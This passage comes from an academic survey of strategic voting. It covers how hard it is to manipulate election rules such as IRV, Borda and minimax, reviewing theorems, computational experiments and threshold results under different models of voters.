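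Isaksson and colleagues had to assume that the rule treats all candidates equally. This is more restrictive than it sounds. Suppose a hundred voters split into five groups of 20, with one group voting A>B>C>D>E, the next B>C>D>E>A, and so on through all five rotations. If the rule treats voters equally, nothing distinguishes one candidate from another, so the rule can't pick a single winner without favouring a candidate. Breaking ties by a fixed order also favours a candidate.

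Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the neutrality assumption. One reason they mention is a 2010 election for the New York State Senate in which the ballot included a dead man, who received 828 votes but could not have won.

The table gives the minimum chance that a random false ballot succeeds, for n voters and k candidates. The definition of ε varies slightly between the theorems.

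| Theorem | Candidates | Must the rule treat candidates equally? | Minimum chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | No | Cε^6/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Yes | ε^2/(10^9 n^4 k^34) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | No | ε^15/(10^41 n^68 k^167) |

These bounds are inverse-polynomial, so the chance shrinks no faster than one divided by a fixed power of the number of voters and candidates. To call a system secure, cryptographers want an attacker's chance of success to shrink faster than that as the key gets longer. The theorems show that no rule far from the immune ones can be secure in this sense on random profiles, however hard its worst cases are.

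### How much the theorems prove

The theorems guarantee only tiny chances. With a hundred voters and five candidates, the bound from Isaksson and colleagues is below one in 10^40, and the one from Mossel and Rácz is below one in 10^293, even if ε is 1. Mossel and Rácz say that their figures are not tight and that they did not try to improve them, because they only wanted to establish how the chance shrinks. The true chances may be far higher, but the theorems cannot show that they are high enough to worry about.

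Friedgut and colleagues give other reasons why hardness might still protect elections. Real votes are not uniformly random, and no theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution, because for any rule some distribution produces only profiles on which nobody can manipulate. IRV would be safe if every election resembled electorate 1. A random voter may also succeed sometimes because a small minority of voters have easy opportunities, while most have none or cannot find them. Finally, an attacker rarely knows all the other ballots. The theorems do not require this knowledge for a blind guess, but a voter needs it to know that a false ballot will work.

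The reply about distributions is correct, but it barely supports the case for hardness. Real elections are usually less close than random ones, so voters have fewer opportunities to manipulate them. An election that nobody can manipulate is safe even under a rule that makes manipulations easy to compute. Evidence that hardness protects voters would have to come from elections in which a successful false ballot exists but a computer cannot find it.

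The theorems also don't help much in choosing between rules. They cover both IRV and the Borda rule, and their bounds are too loose to show which is safer.

### Coalitions and the square root of the electorate

Hardness matters little for coalitions for a different reason, which is that their size usually determines whether they can change the result. If 10,000 voters each pick one of three candidates at random, the gap between two candidates' totals is typically around 80 votes. With a million voters it is around 800, because the typical gap grows with the square root of the number of voters. Among 10,000 voters, a coalition of five can almost never close the gap, while a coalition of a thousand almost always can.

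*An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) describes two theorems about how large a coalition must be to change an election's result. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that, for most rules that award points by position, the chance that a coalition can change the result tends to 0 if the coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the electorate, and to 1 if it grows faster. In 2008 Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved a somewhat looser version for a large class of rules that includes IRV. They also showed that a coalition well above the threshold can usually make any candidate win, and can easily work out how.

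Hard cases can therefore be common only for coalitions near the threshold size, because smaller coalitions almost never have a plan that would work and larger ones can find one easily.

This depends on the other voters being evenly divided. If 52 per cent of them prefer A to B and 48 per cent prefer B to A, A's lead grows in proportion to the electorate, and so must the coalition. Xia drew the same distinction in results on the margin of victory. But needing a larger coalition is again a different kind of protection than hardness, because the organisers' problem is recruiting enough people.

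### Experiments on IRV

Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, argues for testing voting rules by experiment because the theorems don't establish how large the effects are in real elections. Theorems about large electorates can contain large hidden constants, and they often assume that votes are independent, whereas real voters' preferences are correlated.

Walsh's program for IRV follows the count one round at a time. In each round, a lone voter can either let the weakest candidate drop out or, if one vote is enough, save that candidate by ranking them first, so that another drops out. The ballot then stays with the saved candidate, and the voter has no further choice until that candidate is eliminated. An earlier program by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang explored all such paths through the count. In the worst case, its work grows by 62 per cent with each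 extra candidate. Walsh's version abandons a path as soon as the preferred candidate drops out, and stops when it finds one that works.

In one experiment, he generated elections under Impartial Culture with as many candidates as voters. The table shows average times on an ordinary desktop computer of the period.

| Candidates and voters | Earlier program | Walsh's program | Steps in Walsh's program |
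|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 55 |
| 64 of each | 33 seconds | 3 seconds | 963 |
| 128 of each | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 minutes 57 seconds | 159,221 |

The work rises steeply, by about 8 per cent with each added candidate and voter between 64 and 128 of each, but it stays far below the worst case, which would take more than 10^26 steps for 128 candidates. One ballot rarely changes who is in last place, so in most rounds the program has only one path to follow.

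Walsh found similar results with correlated votes and with two sets of real ballots. In one, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. The other came from a hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. To create larger elections, he drew the same ballots repeatedly and added copies of the options. This preserves some of the pattern of real opinions, but repeating ten ballots is a poor substitute for a large electorate.

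Across millions of elections, his program almost always quickly found a successful false ballot or proved that there was none. Finding that there was none was especially common in large electorates. The search was difficult only when there were many voters and many candidates, and in those elections a lone voter had very little chance of changing the result. For these voters, IRV's hardness adds almost nothing to the protection that the size of the electorate already gives them.

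The evidence on coalitions is weaker. Walsh assumed that all members cast the same ballot, which avoids the need to coordinate but excludes plans in which some members keep a weak opponent in the count. With identical ballots, coalitions about as large as the square root of the electorate could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. Searching for a successful plan was hardest for smaller coalitions, which seldom had one.

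### Near misses under veto and the Borda rule

Manipulating veto with weighted votes can require an exact split, as in the example of shareholders with 8, 10, 12 and 14 votes. Walsh tested this rule with three candidates and again found nearly all cases easy when votes were independent, even for coalitions near the threshold. He produced hard cases by making the votes highly correlated and the election evenly balanced, but adding one independent voter made them easy again, presumably because it upset the balance. Since the attack is hard to plan only when the votes balance this exactly, it is unlikely to be hard in practice.

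Under the Borda rule, manipulators can avoid the hard problem by recruiting one more person. Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a simple method for a group that wants to elect a candidate P. Each manipulator in turn ranks P first and then the rivals from the lowest current score to the highest. Suppose two manipulators want P to win outright, and the two other voters have voted A>C>D>B>P and D>B>C>P>A.

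| Ballots counted | A | B | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two other voters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Simple method: add P>A>B>C>D and P>B>C>D>A | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Better plan: add P>A>C>B>D and P>B>D>A>C | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Simple method with a third ballot, P>A>D>C>B | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

With two manipulators, the simple method leaves P tied with B, although a better pair of ballots would elect P. With a third manipulator, the simple method elects P. Zuckerman and his co-authors proved that it never needs more than one manipulator beyond the minimum, however many candidates there are. The opponents of a group of several hundred manipulators can therefore hardly count on the difficulty of finding the perfect plan to protect them, because that plan would save the group at most one person.

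*An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) presents two methods that plan all the manipulators' scores together instead of completing one ballot at a time. The better method found the smallest possible coalition in more than 99 per cent of over 60,000 random elections. In *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) also found the best plan in almost all their random elections. They conclude that hardness may be only a weak barrier to manipulation in practice.

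Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. Under the amendment procedure, which many parliaments use, options face each other in a fixed order and the winner of each majority vote meets the next. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* considers an organiser who wants to get a particular result by adding as few voters as possible. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can always keep the number added within the minimum multiplied by a factor close to the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about three for 20 options. This result still describes the worst case, and an organiser with a larger budget might accept adding more voters than necessary.

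### Control and bribery in practice

An organiser with only a few possible spoilers can test every combination of them. For larger elections, Gábor Erdélyi, Michael Fellows, Jörg Rothe and Lena Schend tested NP-hard control problems under plurality, fallback and a related rule called Bucklin, and found that a computer could often solve them in practice. Fallback resists the most types of control in the earlier table, so their result is another reason not to choose a rule by counting the types it resists.

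Real ballots provide better evidence about bribery. The program by Blom and colleagues needed only seconds to find the margin of victory in an IRV election that an earlier program had failed to solve. A better program may therefore solve a problem that looks hard in practice, and a community that relies on hardness cannot know when someone will write one.

### Few candidates and many voters

Some algorithms are guaranteed to stay manageable as the electorate grows, as long as there are few candidates. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates if it can be solved in a running time that is some function of that number, possibly a very fast-growing one, multiplied by a fixed power of the size of the election. Doubling the number of voters then multiplies the running time by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of candidates. This is better than an algorithm that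 is polynomial for each number of candidates but needs a higher power for each candidate added.

*Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018) gives algorithms of this kind for a general problem that covers bribery, manipulation, and adding or deleting voters. The algorithms work for the Borda rule, minimax, Copeland's rule and several others, and allow a different price for each voter. Earlier methods mostly required equal prices or took far longer as the number of candidates grew.

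This settles a theoretical question more than a practical one. For most of these rules, the algorithm's guaranteed limit on running time is 2 raised to a multiple of k^6 log k, times the cube or fourth power of the number of voters, where k is the number of candidates. With five candidates, k^6 is already 15,625, so no computer could finish a run that took that long. The algorithm may be much faster than its guarantee, but a practical attacker would use simpler methods.

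*Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* (Yang and Guo, 2013) gives a more modest limit for the Borda rule. With two manipulators and k candidates, solving the manipulation problem takes roughly 4^k steps, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. That is about a million steps for 10 candidates and a trillion for 20.

### When candidates stand along a line

Many hard problems become easy when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that every voter's ranking fits the same ordering of the candidates along a line. With 20 candidates, only 524,288 different rankings fit a given line. The order of the candidates also limits how one change affects the rest, which weakens the constructions behind the hardness proofs.

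Choosing spoilers under plurality is an example. On a line, a new candidate can take votes only from the nearest candidate on each side, whereas in the earlier election with 59 voters, one new candidate could take votes from several others at once. This is because any voter between two candidates on the line prefers one of them to everyone further away. The organiser can therefore choose spoilers in polynomial time by working from left to right, keeping track of only the last few candidates chosen, the number added so far, and the score that P needs to beat.

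Faliszewski, Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra, and Rothe showed in 2009 that many hardness results for manipulation and control disappear when preferences are single-peaked. Yang and Guo showed that, under the same restriction, two manipulators can work out in polynomial time how to manipulate a Borda election.

Few electorates fit a line perfectly, so these results don't apply directly to most elections. But they show that the hardness proofs rely on disorderly preferences. Preferences are less disorderly in an electorate that mostly votes along a left-right line. Walsh's IRV experiments with single-peaked votes gave much the same results as his other experiments.

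### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proving that a problem is NP-hard does not establish how slow an algorithm for it must be. To obtain specific limits, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic puzzle with three conditions in each clause that was used in the proof for second-order Copeland. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, by at least some fixed percentage for each one added. Under a stronger version, no method for puzzles with longer clauses can be much faster than trying every combination.

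In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that both versions are false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by one of the company's models. Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For n variables, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time of roughly 2 raised to a multiple of n log log n/√(log n). This grows more slowly than any exponential rate, but still much faster than any polynomial.

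The NP-hardness results for voting rules stand, since they assume neither hypothesis. The limits that lose their support are more specific:

- *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* had used the two hypotheses to argue that trying every combination was essentially the best way to solve several control problems. For adding voters under the amendment procedure, the limit was close to 2^u for u potential new voters, or about a trillion combinations for 40.
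- *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule (2023)* had drawn similar conclusions about adding voters or candidates under another rule based on majority comparisons.
- Knop and colleagues had hoped that others would use the hypothesis to show how close their algorithms were to the best possible. That route is now closed.

The first paper's limits on approximation do not depend on either hypothesis.

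A limit can still hold after its proof is lost. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm brings no improvement for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. One of his examples is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The partition problem behind the weighted veto example is a special case of subset sum, so the algorithm does not help shareholders plan that attack.

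OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) gives no one a faster algorithm in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind OpenAI's best bound tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation removes some theoretical assurances, but the programs that already solve typical cases quickly are a much greater threat to elections.

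### What would settle the question

Hardness does not protect elections with few candidates and equally weighted votes, because a computer can work through the possibilities. For larger elections, the most useful evidence would come from real ballots with perhaps 20 or more options. Researchers would have to identify the cases that some group could manipulate, let its members cast ballots that differ from one another, and record how often good programs failed to find a successful plan in a reasonable time. Random elections that nobody could have manipulated should not count as evidence for or against protection.

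The same test would have to include several rules. Hardness would be a reason to prefer IRV to minimax only if programs often failed on manipulable elections under IRV and rarely failed on them under minimax. The test should also count an attack as successful if it uses one more group member or one more deletion than the minimum, because attackers do not need the smallest plan.

A theorem could support the claim that hardness protects elections if it showed that a successful manipulation is hard to compute in most manipulable elections in a realistic model. Experiments so far make such a result unlikely for a single voter under IRV and for coalitions under the Borda rule. They give less reason to doubt it when a large group must divide its votes among many candidates under IRV.

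## Does the ranking of rules depend on the model of voters?

If hardness gives little protection, people who want to limit strategic voting need a rule that is seldom open to it. IRV had the lowest CM rate in most of the counts so far, but the rate depends on which elections are counted. IRV will have a lower rate than minimax if the model mostly produces elections like electorate 1, and a higher rate if it mostly produces elections like electorate 2.

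### When every ranking is equally likely

Under Impartial Culture, a large electorate divides almost evenly among the candidates. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush showed in 1996 that as such an electorate grows, the CM rate approaches 100 per cent for minimax and for every rule that awards points by position, except veto. With three candidates, the same is true of Coombs. This model therefore cannot separate plurality, the Borda rule and minimax, because a group can almost always change the result under all three.

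de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, prove that the two-round system has the same limit when there are four or more candidates. Suppose four candidates have nearly equal support and C wins. Half the voters prefer A to C. If 70 per cent of them vote for A and the other 30 per cent vote for B, the first round gives A 35 per cent, B 27.5, C 25 and D 12.5. C is out, and A beats B in the runoff by about 52 to 48, because a third of the voters outside the group also prefer A to B.

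With three candidates this plan narrowly fails, because the group would have to give A more than two-thirds of its votes to win the runoff but less than two-thirds to get B past C. Whether a group can succeed then depends on small random differences in the candidates' support. Dominique Lepelley and Fabrice Valognes found in 1999 that the limit in this case is below 100 per cent.

IRV gives the same results as the two-round system with three candidates, but its limit stays below 100 per cent for any number of candidates. De Panafieu and colleagues calculated it for up to fourteen:

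| Candidates | Limiting CM rate of IRV under Impartial Culture (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 49.9 |
| 6 | 62.2 |
| 8 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 88.0 |
| 14 | 96.2 |

The figure for three candidates agrees with the 17 per cent that Green-Armytage found by simulation. With fourteen candidates, IRV has almost no advantage over a rule that is always manipulable, and the limit approaches 100 per cent as the number of candidates grows.

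These figures are the probability that no candidate is a Super Condorcet Winner, one who has more than the average share of first places in every field that includes them and so protects IRV from manipulation. The new result is that, in a large electorate under Impartial Culture, a group can almost always manipulate the election when there is no such candidate. Suppose the winner, W, has less than the average share in some smaller field. The group first gets everyone outside that field eliminated, then spreads its votes among W's remaining rivals so that W comes last. All its members rank W last, so they prefer whoever wins instead. This takes only a tiny share of the voters, because the candidates are almost level at every stage.

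Many researchers treat Impartial Culture as a worst case, in which preferences are as evenly balanced as possible. Even in this case, nobody knows whether IRV has the lowest limit of all the rules that treat voters and candidates equally.

### A model with one favoured ranking

In 1967 Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent, who were studying majority cycles, proposed a model now called the Perturbed Culture. Each voter has the same fixed ranking, say A>B>C>D>E, with probability θ, and otherwise has a ranking drawn at random. Impartial Culture is the case where θ is 0. If θ is 10 per cent, about a tenth of the voters share the fixed ranking and the rest have no common tendency.

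Under Impartial Culture, the probability of having no Condorcet winner stays above 0 however large the electorate. Under the Perturbed Culture, it falls to 0 as the electorate grows, however small θ is. The Perturbed Culture is closer to the evidence on this point, since 99.3 and 99.98 per cent of profiles have a Condorcet winner in the two collections of ballots that Durand used to test the model.

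The model also makes CM rates easy to calculate, because a large electorate almost always stays close to its expected proportions. Take plurality with m candidates. A comes first for all the voters with the fixed ranking and for one in m of the others, so A's share is θ + (1−θ)/m. Only voters with random rankings can prefer B to A, and half of them do, which makes (1−θ)/2. The best they can do is all vote for B, and they succeed if

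(1−θ)/2 > θ + (1−θ)/m.

Multiplying by 2m and collecting the terms in θ gives θ < (m−2)/(3m−2). With five candidates the threshold is 3/13, or about 23 per cent. If θ is 10 per cent, A has 28 per cent of first places, and the 45 per cent who prefer B can easily overtake A. If θ is 30 per cent, A has 44 per cent, and the 35 per cent who prefer B are too few to do so.

As the number of voters grows, plurality's CM rate approaches 100 per cent if θ is below the threshold and 0 if it is above. Durand compares this abrupt change, which physicists call a phase transition, to a magnet losing its magnetism above a certain temperature. The rate converges exponentially fast in the number of voters, so the limits are a good guide to finite elections unless θ is close to the threshold. At the threshold itself, simulations suggest that the rate approaches a value between 0 and 100 per cent, and that this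 value is higher when there are more candidates.

B's supporters have a harder task under the two-round system. A would beat B in a runoff, so they have to keep A out of it by raising both B and a third candidate above A's share of first places. Because they need enough votes to do both, the threshold falls to (m−3)/(5m−3), which is 1/11 (about 9 per cent) with five candidates and 0 with three.

### Why IRV needs so little agreement

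Under IRV the threshold is 0 for any number of candidates. In a field of k candidates that includes A, A's expected share of first places is θ + (1−θ)/k. The average share is 1/k, so A is above average in every field whenever θ is above 0. A is then a Super Condorcet Winner, and no group can profit from false ballots.

This also protects Condorcet-IRV and several similar rules. Durand points out that a Super Condorcet Winner is less remarkable than the name suggests. If preferences were perfectly balanced, every candidate would have the average share in every field, so a slight general preference for one candidate is enough to make that candidate a Super Condorcet Winner.

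However, "any θ above 0" applies only to very large electorates. If θ is 1 per cent, A's expected share of the vote against B is 50.5 per cent. With 10,000 voters, A fails to win a majority about one time in six, but with a million voters this almost never happens.

### Thresholds for the other rules

In 2026 Durand extended the calculation to all the standard rules that use rankings. Minimax is an example of how the reasoning changes when voters can bury a rival. Suppose A is winning and a group wants B to win instead. The group cannot increase the share of voters who rank B above A, because its members already do. That share is (1−θ)/2, so B's lowest support in any head-to-head contest cannot be higher than that.

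The group can, however, reduce A's support in another contest by burying A below C. Against C, A then keeps only the voters who prefer A to both B and C, who are everyone with the fixed ranking and a third of the others, or θ + (1−θ)/3. A is safe if this share is more than (1−θ)/2, which is true when θ is above 1/7. The number of candidates does not matter, since the plan involves only three of them.

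This reasoning does not depend on the Perturbed Culture. In any profile, Durand calls A a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner if, for any rivals B and C, more voters prefer A to both of them than prefer B to A. B and C may be the same candidate, so A must beat every rival head-to-head. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young's rule all elect such a candidate, and no group of voters can profit from false ballots. Young's rule elects the candidate who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest voters removed.

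In electorate 1, B does not meet the condition, because only 44 voters prefer B to both A and C while 46 prefer A to B, and burying works. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. B also fails it in electorate 2, where 25 voters prefer B to both rivals and 35 prefer C to B, yet nobody can manipulate minimax there.

Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, needs more agreement among voters than minimax does when there are more than three candidates. With three, both rules require the same θ. A group can bury A below several rivals at once, and under Baldwin's rule the losses to A's Borda score add up. A is safe if A's Borda score would stay above average in every set of remaining candidates, however the group voted. Durand calls such a candidate a Set-Safe Condorcet Winner.

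A still stronger condition protects every Condorcet rule. If, for every pair of rivals B and C, more than half of all voters prefer A to both, no group can make A appear to lose a head-to-head contest. A is then a Resistant Condorcet Winner, and every Condorcet rule elects A whatever the group does. In the Perturbed Culture this requires θ + (1−θ)/3 to be more than 1/2, so θ must be above 1/4. No Condorcet rule has a higher threshold. Black's rule, which elects the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner, has a threshold of 1/4, while Condorcet-IRV has a threshold of 0. These two rules differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, which hardly ever happens with sincere ballots in this model. But burying can create such a situation, and whether it succeeds then depends on the rule.

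| Rules | Threshold with m candidates | 5 candidates | 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV, Condorcet-IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round system | (m−3)/(5m−3) | 1/11 (9%) | 2/13 (15%) |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m−2)/(4m−5) | 1/5 (20%) | 3/13 (23%) |
| Plurality | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 3/13 (23%) | 9/31 (29%) |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/4 (25%) |
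| Coombs | (m−1)/(3m−1) | 2/7 (29%) | 5/16 (31%) |
| Bucklin | (m−2)/(2m−2) | 3/8 (38%) | 9/20 (45%) |
| Borda | (m−2)/(m+1) | 1/2 (50%) | 3/4 (75%) |
| Kim–Roush | (m−2)/m | 3/5 (60%) | 9/11 (82%) |
| Veto | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

Nanson's rule works like Baldwin's but eliminates everyone with a below-average Borda score at once. Kemeny's rule elects the top candidate in the ranking that disagrees least with voters' pairwise preferences. Slater's does the same but uses only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Bucklin counts first places, then adds second places, then third places, and so on until somebody has a majority. Kim–Roush repeatedly eliminates every candidate with more than the average number of last places. For Slater with three candidates, and Copeland with three or four, the threshold depends on how officials break ties.

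The Borda rule needs so much agreement because a voter with the fixed ranking gives A only one point more than B, while a voter who ranks B first and A last gives B a lead of four points with five candidates and ten with eleven. Under veto, no agreement short of unanimity is enough, because voters with the fixed ranking all put the same candidate last and score the others equally. The few voters with random rankings then choose among the rest.

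The ranking also depends on the number of candidates. The two-round system does better than minimax with up to eight candidates, equally well with nine and worse with more. Plurality has the same threshold as minimax with three candidates, the same threshold as Black's rule with six, and a worse threshold than both with more than six.

### Tests on film ratings and American elections

Durand compared these predictions with two collections of ballots. The first comes from Netflix users, who gave films one to five stars. Each film counts as a candidate, and the voters are the users who rated all the films in a set. There are 2,243 sets, each with 3 to 11 films and 1,000 to 91,880 voters. The second comes from FairVote and covers 162 American elections held under IRV, each with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters.

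Many Netflix users gave several films the same number of stars, and many voters in the FairVote data ranked only some of the candidates. To get complete rankings, Durand put the tied or unranked candidates in random order, repeating this several times for each set of ballots. This produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles.

IRV was secure in 95.9 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 96.3 per cent of the FairVote profiles. A Super Condorcet Winner existed in 94.1 and 96.2 per cent of them respectively, so this condition accounts for nearly all the cases in which IRV was secure. With the Netflix ballots, IRV's CM rate stayed below 12 per cent even with 11 candidates.

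The families in the table also appeared in the data. With five or more candidates, the CM rates of minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young were within half a percentage point of each other in both collections. The rates in the Baldwin family were equally close, apart from some uncertainty about Dodgson's rule, for which the program left about 5 per cent of the profiles undecided. The rules' definitions give little reason to expect Young's rule to behave like minimax or Kemeny's like Baldwin's, so this is good evidence that the model captures something real.

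With five candidates, the observed order of the rules closely matched the predicted one in both collections. With Netflix films as the candidates, the two-round system fell behind minimax when their number rose from seven to eight, slightly earlier than predicted. Durand did not fit the model to the data, and its only input was the number of candidates.

The FairVote ballots were much harder to manipulate overall than the Netflix ballots, yet the order of the rules was nearly the same. The thresholds can explain this. Suppose elections differ in how strongly voters favour one candidate, and a rule is open to manipulation whenever that support falls below the rule's threshold. In any mix of elections, at least as many fall below a high threshold as below a low one, so a change in the mix can raise or lower all the CM rates without changing their order.

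Some rules did not fit:

- Coombs was always more manipulable than predicted.
- Bucklin was more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less with larger numbers.
- Veto and Kim–Roush had almost identical CM rates despite their different thresholds, and with few candidates both did better against the other rules than predicted.

These failures probably come from the lower half of the fixed ranking. A is the favourite, but the model gives A as many expected last places as B, C or D, and only E gets more. In a real election, few voters are likely to rank a broadly popular candidate last. Bucklin has a similar problem, since the model gives B the advantage over A at second place. The model is therefore least reliable for rules that depend on something other than first places and head-to-head contests.

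The ballots have weaknesses too. The evidence from politics comes from 162 elections, because the 10,044 profiles include different random completions of the same ballots. The 3.7 per cent of FairVote profiles in which IRV was not secure therefore correspond to about six elections. Filling in missing places at random also adds some Impartial Culture to the lower part of every ballot, which matters more for the Borda rule and veto than for plurality. Because all the elections used IRV, candidates decided whether to stand knowing that rule would be used. A moderate who expected to be eliminated early may have stayed out.

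The model does not cover approval or range voting, because a ranking does not determine a sincere ballot under either rule. Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, tested these two rules alongside ranking-based ones, using several models and ballots from real experiments, and found range voting, approval voting and the Borda rule particularly manipulable. Such findings about range voting depend on how sincere voters use the scale.

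### When no candidate has broad first-place support

The Perturbed Culture gives one candidate an advantage in every possible field, which is what IRV needs. A small change to the model reverses the comparison between IRV and minimax. Suppose the share θ of voters who agreed on one ranking instead divide in the proportions of electorate 2, with 40 per cent voting A>B>C, 25 per cent B>C>A and 35 per cent C>B>A. The remaining voters still have random rankings.

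In a large electorate of this kind, B is the Condorcet winner at any θ above 0 but has the fewest first places, so IRV eliminates B and elects C. The majority who prefer B to C can elect B by ranking B first. IRV is therefore open to manipulation at every θ above 0, the same range in which it was secure in the original model. Minimax elects B. If θ is below 10/13, or about 77 per cent, C's supporters can still elect C by burying B under A. Above that level the same ballots elect A, whom most of C's supporters like least, and minimax is secure.

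Electorate 2 is single-peaked, with B between A and C. In one dimension, a candidate in the middle can be everyone's first or second choice while rivals on either side take most of the first places. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compares 22 rules in random models and reports that IRV and its variants are generally the most resistant, but that this "seems to fail when the culture is single-peaked". Veto with a Condorcet step also did better than IRV in the one-dimensional model of Green-Armytage and colleagues. In electorate 2, the false ballots that elect C under Condorcet-IRV would elect A if the rule fell back on veto instead.

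Green-Armytage and colleagues compared their sources of elections by correlating the resistance scores of all 54 rules under each one. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The German and American surveys correlate at 0.99, and impartial anonymous culture correlates at 0.97 or more with both. The one-dimensional model correlates at only 0.76 to 0.83 with these three, and Impartial Culture at only 0.57 to 0.62. The one-dimensional model and Impartial Culture correlate at 0.33 with each other.

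They conclude that the two outliers are probably the least realistic. In the one-dimensional model, for instance, only two candidates in any election are ever anybody's last choice, however many stand, which is very different from ballots in elections to public office. The agreement between the surveys supports the conclusion more strongly, because it comes from people rating actual politicians in two countries.

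An electorate that does not fit a line perfectly can still cause trouble for IRV if supporters of two large camps rank the same moderate second and few people rank that moderate first. The high share of profiles with a Super Condorcet Winner suggests that this pattern was rare in the elections FairVote collected and among Netflix users. It offers little assurance to a country where a centre party regularly comes third in first choices but would beat either larger rival head to head.

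### Comparisons that hold in every model

Some comparisons between rules don't require a model of voters. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding a Condorcet step to almost any familiar rule never makes a profile manipulable if it wasn't already. The new rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the original rule's winner. The proof requires only that, under the original rule, a majority who know how everyone else will vote can elect any candidate they like.

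1. Suppose nobody can manipulate the original rule on some profile, and W wins. If a majority preferred another candidate to W, they could have elected that candidate. So W beats everyone head to head, and the new rule elects W too.

2. Now suppose some group could make Q win under the new rule. The majority who prefer W to Q are not in the group, so W still beats Q on the altered ballots, and Q is not the Condorcet winner.

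3. The new rule must therefore have elected Q by falling back on the original rule. But then the same false ballots would have elected Q under the original rule, which contradicts the assumption that nobody could manipulate it.

The theorem covers plurality, the Borda rule, IRV, Coombs, approval voting and range voting, but not veto, under which a majority cannot always elect the candidate it wants. If 48 voters rank A>B>C, 49 rank B>C>A and three rank C>A>B, B wins under veto and no group can change that. With a Condorcet step, B still wins if everyone votes sincerely, because the majority preferences form a cycle, but the 51 voters who prefer A to B can make A the Condorcet winner by all ranking A first.

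How much the step helps depends on the electorate. In the German surveys, it raised the share of secure elections from 62 to 77 per cent for the Borda rule and from 66 to 76 per cent for Coombs, but only from 77 to 80 per cent for plurality. With three candidates, the step does not change IRV's CM rate in any model.

Durand's 2015 thesis reaches a similar conclusion about Condorcet steps and adds a result about ballots. Under an assumption that holds whenever voters' preferences are independent, every rule has a counterpart that uses only rankings, shares certain of its properties and is no more manipulable. Under that assumption, anyone looking for the reasonable rule with the lowest CM rate therefore need only consider Condorcet rules that use rankings.

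These results give a reason to prefer Condorcet-IRV to IRV, or Black's rule to the Borda rule, even if we know nothing about the voters. They do not help to choose between Condorcet-IRV and minimax, because both are Condorcet rules.

### Evidence that would decide between the models

The case for IRV and Condorcet-IRV is strong for elections in which one candidate has broad support. Theory, surveys and ballots all support it, and the theory explains why it holds. The dispute is about how often elections lack such a candidate, and more simulations of electorates that have one will not resolve it.

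Durand suggests repeating the analysis with other models, including Mallows, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more it differs from a central one. Preliminary work indicates that IRV's CM rate also falls to 0 in that model when voters agree even slightly. This is a weak test, because Mallows again has a single central ranking. Durand also proposes mixtures of such models, which would be more informative. A mixture with two central rankings that put different candidates first but the same candidate second can produce electorates like the second one.

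The most useful data would be complete rankings from many separate elections, held under different rules and in countries with different party systems. Surveys could collect these rankings separately from the official ballots, so that strategic voting and limits on how many candidates voters may rank would not distort them. Researchers could then count each election once and record whether it had a Super Condorcet Winner, a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner, both or neither. An election can have a Pair-Safe Condorcet Winner but no Super Condorcet Winner, for example when a moderate has few first places but very wide support. Such an election is secure under minimax but may not be under IRV.

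If they are rare everywhere, IRV's lead depends little on the model, but if they are common where there is a strong centre party, the choice of rule should depend on the place. A city or association that has complete rankings from its own past elections can make the same count without waiting for a general model, though it would need a fair number of contests before a difference of a few percentage points meant anything.

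## Lone voters, coalitions and what they know

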